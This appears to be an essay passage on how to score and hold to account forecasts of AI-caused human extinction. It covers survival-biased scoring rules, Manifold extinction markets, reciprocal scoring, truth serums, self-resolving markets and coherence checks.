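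A single forecast can have more than one of these problems. A p(doom) for 2100, for example, will resolve too late to be useful if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to observe the outcome if it doesn't.

### Paying forecasters who have to survive to collect

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. In one of Lehmann's examples, a manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the person answering will be paid only if the firm survives, and their best answer is therefore 0%.

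The Brier score fails in the same way. Its expected penalty, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² for credence p and report q, loses the first term if nobody can impose the penalty after an extinction. That leaves

(1 − p)q².

If a Brier score can be collected only when people survive, a forecaster who believes the probability of catastrophe is p and reports q has an expected penalty of (1 − p)q². This penalty is lowest at q = 0 for every p below 1. Suppose an organiser promises to pay $100 × (1 − q²) in any future where people are still alive. A forecaster with a credence of 30% would collect $91 for an honest answer and $100 for saying 0%. One with a credence of 90% would collect $19 for an honest answer and $100 for saying 0%. The log score has the same flaw.

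Lehmann points out that a scorer can check only a random sample of reports without weakening the incentive to report honestly, because random checks reduce the expected reward for every answer by the same proportion. The problem with extinction forecasts is that the check fails in exactly the cases where the answer is yes.

Paying the forecaster first, as in a prepaid bet, removes the flaw. If a forecaster states a probability q of catastrophe, an organiser could pay them $100 × (2q − q²) immediately and demand $200 × q back if the world survives. Ignoring interest, a forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to gain $100 × (2pq − q²), which is highest when q = p. Someone who believes 30% and reports it would receive $51, owe $60 if the world survives, and expect to gain $9. Claiming 50% would lower the expected gain to $5, and claiming 0% would lower it to nothing. But default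 and cheap loans would weaken this scheme, as they weaken prepaid bets.

### Extinction markets on Manifold

In a prediction market on human extinction, a Yes share pays out only if its owner is dead, while a No share pays 1 mana in every future where anyone can spend it. If the wait is short, a No share is therefore worth buying at almost any price. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that traders have an incentive to bet on No whatever they believe.

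That should push prices towards zero, but it hasn't always. In June 2026 a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator* page. Holding a No share until 2100 would earn only about 0.2% a year, so sceptics have almost no reason to correct the price, as in Manifold's other long-term markets. Someone who buys Yes can profit only by selling later to a trader who will pay more. The 14% is therefore weak evidence of what the traders believe.

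The rules of these markets show how hard it is to write an enforceable condition for Yes. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* resolves No if at least one biological human is alive on 1 January 2030, but its rules give no condition for resolving Yes. A trader who asked about this was told that Yes was certainly intended, but that nobody could promise to carry it out. One exception came up in the discussion: if everybody had been uploaded to computers, no biological humans would remain, but the uploads could still collect their winnings. *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, includes one on whether an AI that wipes out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

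Other markets cancel the trades if everyone dies. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason* gives 33% to a slump in AI progress, 27% to a benign superintelligence and 17% to an international moratorium. If the world is "unambiguously dead", the market resolves as "N/A" and everyone's stakes are returned. This gives traders a reason to be honest, because their trades count only in futures where they can be paid. But the prices are conditional on humanity surviving, so they don't measure how likely survival is.

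A question that is cancelled unless a condition is met can also stay open indefinitely. *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is a Manifold market on whether Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong. Twenty traders had put the chance at 34%. The market can't resolve until AI systems earn a larger share of world output than human workers do, and its closing date is in 2300. Even if the condition holds, the result will mainly show how willing Yudkowsky is to admit a mistake.

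The opposite design pays only after an extinction. Manifold's question *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* gave Anthropic 55% and OpenAI 48% in May 2026. None of its nine traders could ever collect on a correct answer, so it is closer to an opinion poll than a market.

In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a LessWrong user called Scrooge McDuck proposes replacing a market on extinction with a set of markets on whether AI will cause various smaller numbers of deaths. Traders can collect after a disaster that kills ten million people, and the way prices fall as the death toll rises might suggest a probability of extinction. Astronomers extrapolate similarly from small asteroid impacts to large ones. The extrapolation is riskier for AI because an accident that kills ten million people and a takeover that kills everyone might have quite different causes.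 These markets can hold traders to account only for their forecasts of the smaller disasters.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, replace the missing outcome with another group's forecast. Their method works like this:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them at random into two teams that can't communicate.
2. The members of each team research the question, discuss it and submit individual forecasts.
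3. The organiser works out the median of each team.
4. Each forecaster earns more the smaller the squared gap between their own forecast and the other team's median.

Suppose one team's members put the chance of some catastrophe at 2%, 3% and 10%, and the other team's members put it at 1%, 4% and 6%. The organiser scores each of the first team's forecasts by its squared gap from the second team's median of 4%. The squared gaps are 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.0036, so the forecaster who said 3% earns the most and the one who said 10% earns the least, even if 10% is the best estimate.

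Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't by itself give them a reason to work hard. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can guess 0 with no effort, find 100 million with a quick web search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could settle on any of these numbers, because anyone who then changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by answering 500 million.

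The example assumes that everyone who does the modelling gets the same answer. Suppose instead that everyone starts from a well-known guess of 100 million and averages it with the result of their own research. Anna's research gives 500 million, so she believes 300 million. That is also her best guess of what Bob's research will show. She expects Bob to average it with the well-known guess and arrive at 200 million. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards her for reporting 200 million instead of the 300 million she believes. If Bob reasons about her in the same way, both answers move even closer to the well-known guess.

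Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams that share information freely will rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. To discourage laziness and cheating, they suggest hiding who is on which team, requiring visible contributions to the discussion, and having outside judges rate the written reasoning.

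Karger and colleagues ran two studies. In one, in June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers told one group that it would be rewarded for accuracy, a second that it would be rewarded for how close its forecasts were to those of a superforecaster panel, and a third that prizes were random. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

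That is encouraging, but Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, not of people like themselves, and that the researchers scored those superforecasters against real outcomes. Aiming at the truth was therefore a sensible way to match them. If two teams forecast extinction and each is scored only against the other, neither has the incentive to be accurate that comes from being scored against an outcome.

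The second study, in the summer of 2020, did have two teams predict each other's estimates. About two dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The agreement and the speed would be useful to a government in a crisis.

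Nobody can score the policy estimates, because the government never carried out most of them as described. Later research broadly supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning only gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the later studies covered less strict orders.

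The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against official counts, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the count had already reached about 317,000 by late September. Forecasters can evidently agree about which policies are best and still badly misjudge the epidemic.

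In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 people who answered said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Reciprocal scores in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and their reciprocal score depended on those predictions. They therefore couldn't raise the score by misreporting their own p(doom), but working harder on that estimate didn't raise it either, unless the work helped them predict other people's forecasts. The institute encouraged that work separately, with prizes for good written rationales.

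The best predictors of other people's forecasts were less worried than their colleagues.

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The institute says that if people with better reciprocal scores are also more accurate, that would be a reason to give the lower figures more weight. But the last column covers only 16 superforecasters and five experts. The institute also found that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and argued with for years. The two groups predicted the experts equally well. And since people tend to assume that others think as they do, someone with typical opinions can get a good reciprocal score without special insight.

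Karger and colleagues report in their published analysis of the tournament that the people most convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They connect this with the fact that long-range forecasts can't be proved wrong any time soon. The forecasts could also be sincere, because someone who thinks that only much stronger AI will be dangerous should give higher probabilities for later dates.

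### Agreement around a published number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that publishing the tournament's results has made the method less useful. Anyone who has to guess other forecasters' p(doom) can now start from the published medians and adjust them slightly. Estimates would cluster more tightly without any new evidence, and the clustering might look like progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about AI extinction, because they think there is so little evidence to study.

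In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call scores based on outcomes the "gold standard" and scores based on other forecasters' forecasts the "silver standard". They don't claim that agreement is truth, and they would trust the second kind of score only where it reduces random error or bias, or helps to predict things that people can check. They would also ask for a reciprocal forecast alongside every long-range question, so that forecasters get some feedback within days.

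This is a good answer to the charge that reciprocal scoring confuses agreement with truth, but an honest, hard-working forecaster who knows that everyone has seen the figure of 0.38% still has a good reason to stay near it. Success on short-term questions wouldn't rule out this problem on long-term ones, because short-term questions have evidence that can pull forecasters away from a published figure. An organiser could avoid the problem for a while by asking questions that don't yet have a published median.

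Comparing forecasters with one another has an advantage even when outcomes are available. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that outcomes are partly luck, which adds error to any measure of skill that uses them. Another version of this comparison, which Karger and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tests whether people can predict what each of several rival schools of thought would forecast. A sceptic would have to know what worried researchers expect from the next generation of AI, and those researchers would have to know what the sceptic expects. That would hold both sides to account for understanding each other, whichever is right.

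### Truth serums

Reciprocal scoring pays Anna to hide part of what she knows. Economists and computer scientists have designed "peer prediction" methods to avoid this by using the fact that a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It asks for your answer and for your estimate of how many people will give each answer. You earn one reward for predicting the shares accurately and another if your own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second reward is

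ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean.

Suppose researchers ask people whether they find the evidence about AI alarming. Everyone starts by thinking the true share of alarmed people is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. Alarmed people take their own reaction as evidence for the higher figure and predict a share of 50%. The others predict 33%. The table shows the reward for each answer.

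| True share alarmed | Average prediction | Reward for "alarming" | Reward for "not alarming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | 36% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

An alarmed person now thinks the 60% case is three times as likely as the other. They expect a reward of 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or 0.11, from telling the truth and −0.19 from lying. Someone who isn't alarmed expects 0.05 from telling the truth and −0.28 from lying. Both expect a higher reward from telling the truth, even if they think they are in a minority.

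The truth serum's scores don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. If the available evidence misleads everybody, it rewards them for sincerely reporting their mistaken beliefs, so it holds people to account only for honesty. It also works only with a fixed list of answers, so researchers would have to sort p(doom) figures into bands. It needs a large group of people who share the same starting beliefs and don't collude. Lehmann notes that in publicly available data, people's starting beliefs often differ greatly.

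There is little evidence that people respond to the mathematics. In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers didn't explain the scoring and told participants only that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works quite well. In one experiment, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the money was real. Others who got the hypothetical question with the warning about honesty said 47%. When researchers let people play a simple peer prediction game repeatedly and showed them the payoffs, they soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than a control group paid a flat fee. Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on these methods in policy, business or science.

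### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which the last trader's forecast serves as the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last few traders get a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, using

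r ln(q/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s)),

where s is the previous forecast, q is the trader's own and r is the last one. Someone who moves the forecast from 5% to 10% earns 0.036 if the last trader says 12% and loses 0.024 if the last trader says 4%.

This rewards honesty because a trader who believes 10% should expect the last forecast, r, which draws on more information, to average 10%. The payment is linear in r, so the trader's expected payment is the same as if the real outcome settled the market. A trader may still be tempted to mislead later traders with a false forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by leaving enough traders, each with new evidence, between every scored trader and the end of the market.

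The proof requires every trader to be rational, indifferent to risk and aware that the others are too. The traders must also start with the same beliefs, and their pieces of evidence must be independent given the true answer. Ordinary prediction markets need similar conditions to guarantee honesty, but the eventual outcome corrects their mistakes.

These conditions look doubtful for p(doom). People who start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and keep exchanging information must eventually agree, according to a theorem by Robert Aumann and later work that built on it. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months, but their forecasts stayed far apart. Either they started with different beliefs or they didn't reason and communicate as the theorem requires.

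Shared sources are an even bigger problem. Suppose a trader starts at 5% and then sees five others each report a piece of evidence that is twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. If the five pieces are independent, together they multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 63%. If all five traders have read the same essay, the odds should only double, which gives about 10%. If later traders mistake the essay for five separate discoveries, the market will close near 63% and pay those who helped move it there. This mistake would be easy to make in the AI safety community, which is small and whose members read one another constantly. A self-resolving market thus rewards traders for adding what later traders find convincing, which is close to rewarding them for the truth only if the later traders are better informed.

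Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* takes the idea of a later judge much further. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and "superintelligences" in 2100 about what probability of doom before 2075 was correct in 2023. Respondents could weigh arguments and evidence as well as the outcome, but all of them would be survivors. Suppose that in 2023 AI was equally likely to carry an 80% risk of doom or no risk, so that the right credence was 40%. Survival would be evidence that AI had been safe, and survivors who asked how large the risk had been would estimate it at about 13%. They would have to set aside what they had learned since 2023 to judge the forecasters fairly.

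### Checking whether the numbers fit together

A critic can test forecasts for consistency without an outcome or another forecaster. The movement test examines one credence over time, and a coherence check compares several credences at once. For example, a trader on Manifold noticed that the market on extinction from any cause by 2030 was priced lower than one on AI wiping out humanity. A coherent forecaster could not give those probabilities if both markets covered the same period, because extinction from any cause includes extinction by AI.

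In the same discussion, the trader ran a longer check on Metaculus by multiplying the crowd's probabilities for five steps: a weak form of AGI by the start of 2027 (50%), superintelligence within three years of that (48%), a bad transition to a world with superintelligence (50%), an AI catastrophe that kills at least 95% of people if it kills 10% (75%), and extinction if the population falls that far (40%). The product is 3.6%, but the crowd's direct forecast of extinction from any cause by 2100, seven decades after the latest date for the superintelligence step, was 1.4%.

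The discrepancy is worth explaining, but it isn't a strict contradiction. Metaculus defined a good transition as one guided by widely held moral ideals, so a bad one could leave everybody alive. The trader also treated the steps as independent, and thought that accounting for the links between them would raise the result further. And different people answered each question, so each person's forecasts could be coherent even if the crowd's aren't.

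Conditional forecasts allow stricter checks. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100* is a market on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, given various earlier events. In one copy from 2026, it had only two traders, so its prices are useful only as an illustration.

| Earlier event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
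| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Somebody shuts down an AI system before 2050 because it seeks power | 45% | 13% |

Either revenue will double at that rate or it won't, so the first row implies an overall chance between 5% and 13%. Likewise, the second row implies a chance between 13% and 45%. Both rows can be right only if the overall chance is exactly 13%, which would require certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050. At least one of these prices should change, and we can see that without waiting until 2100.

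The tournament's follow-up survey can be checked in the same way. The median superforecaster who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and put it at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Anyone who holds both views must think AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5% likely, because a higher probability would push the overall risk above 0.225%. The AI experts' medians were 2% and 6%, which imply at most 33%. These limits are approximate, because a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities do, and because the survey defined extinction slightly differently from the tournament. But a critic could apply the same check to any individual who gives both risk estimates and a probability of AGI by 2070.

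Coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who gives 0% to every catastrophe is coherent, and so is someone who is certain that one will happen. The check holds forecasters to account for consistency and can expose careless thinking, but it can't show which of two coherent forecasters is closer to the truth.

### Conditional forecasts and nearer events

A conditional forecast is more useful when its condition will be settled soon. The same Manifold page gave a 34% chance of catastrophe if AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, and 8% if it doesn't. By 2030 everyone should know which figure applies. A forecaster who had published both would then have to adopt that figure or explain the change of mind, as Christiano committed to doing before the Mathematical Olympiad. Readers can score a forecast of the disempowerment itself against what happens, but for the 34% and the 8%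 they can check only whether the forecaster updated as promised or explained why not.

In 2022, Karger and colleagues recommended using clusters of early warning signs that are each related to the distant outcome but not too closely related to one another. We would learn little more from five signs that all depend on the speed of AI progress than from one.

These forecasts don't measure cause and effect, though they are easy to misread that way. Shutting down a power-seeking AI would show that such systems exist, which is bad news even if the shutdown helps. The prices of 45% and 13% therefore don't mean that a shutdown makes catastrophe more likely. *Reciprocal Scoring* gives the example of a mask mandate, which governments are more likely to introduce when many people are dying. It proposes asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else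 stayed the same. Policymakers need that answer, but nobody can score it if the government does something else.

The usual remedy is to cancel a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. Forecasters then still have an incentive to report what they believe, as long as their forecasts don't affect whether the condition is met. But the less likely the condition is, the less reason they have to think carefully about the forecast. And even if the condition is met, a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to be paid.

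### Reasons on the record

Forecasters can also write down their reasons in advance and let others review them later. This works for a single forecast, whereas a Brier score needs many. The 2022 tournament produced a large set of such reasons, because each team had to summarise its members' arguments. Some forecasters doubted that adding computing power would keep improving AI, and thought new breakthroughs would be necessary. Some thought people wouldn't let AI control critical systems because the risk would be obvious. On the other side, some argued that safety research was progressing more slowly than AI.

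Reviewers can examine these claims before 2100. AI's unexpectedly high scores on the tournament's four resolved test questions already count against the doubts about rapid progress. Reviewers can also observe from year to year whether people give AI control over critical systems.

But the teams' summaries don't show how much a forecast depended on any one reason. A forecaster who abandons one argument can say the others were always more important. To prevent this, forecasters could state in advance how much each reason matters, for example by writing that their 1% would become 4% if companies let AI run power grids without supervision. Someone other than the forecaster should then decide whether that has happened, using a definition both sides have accepted.

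This method answers Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification more directly than the others described here, because it holds forecasters to account for whether their reasons are true. It works only for reasons that people can check now, such as claims about what companies do with AI. Nobody can test claims about what a superintelligence would want until somebody builds one.
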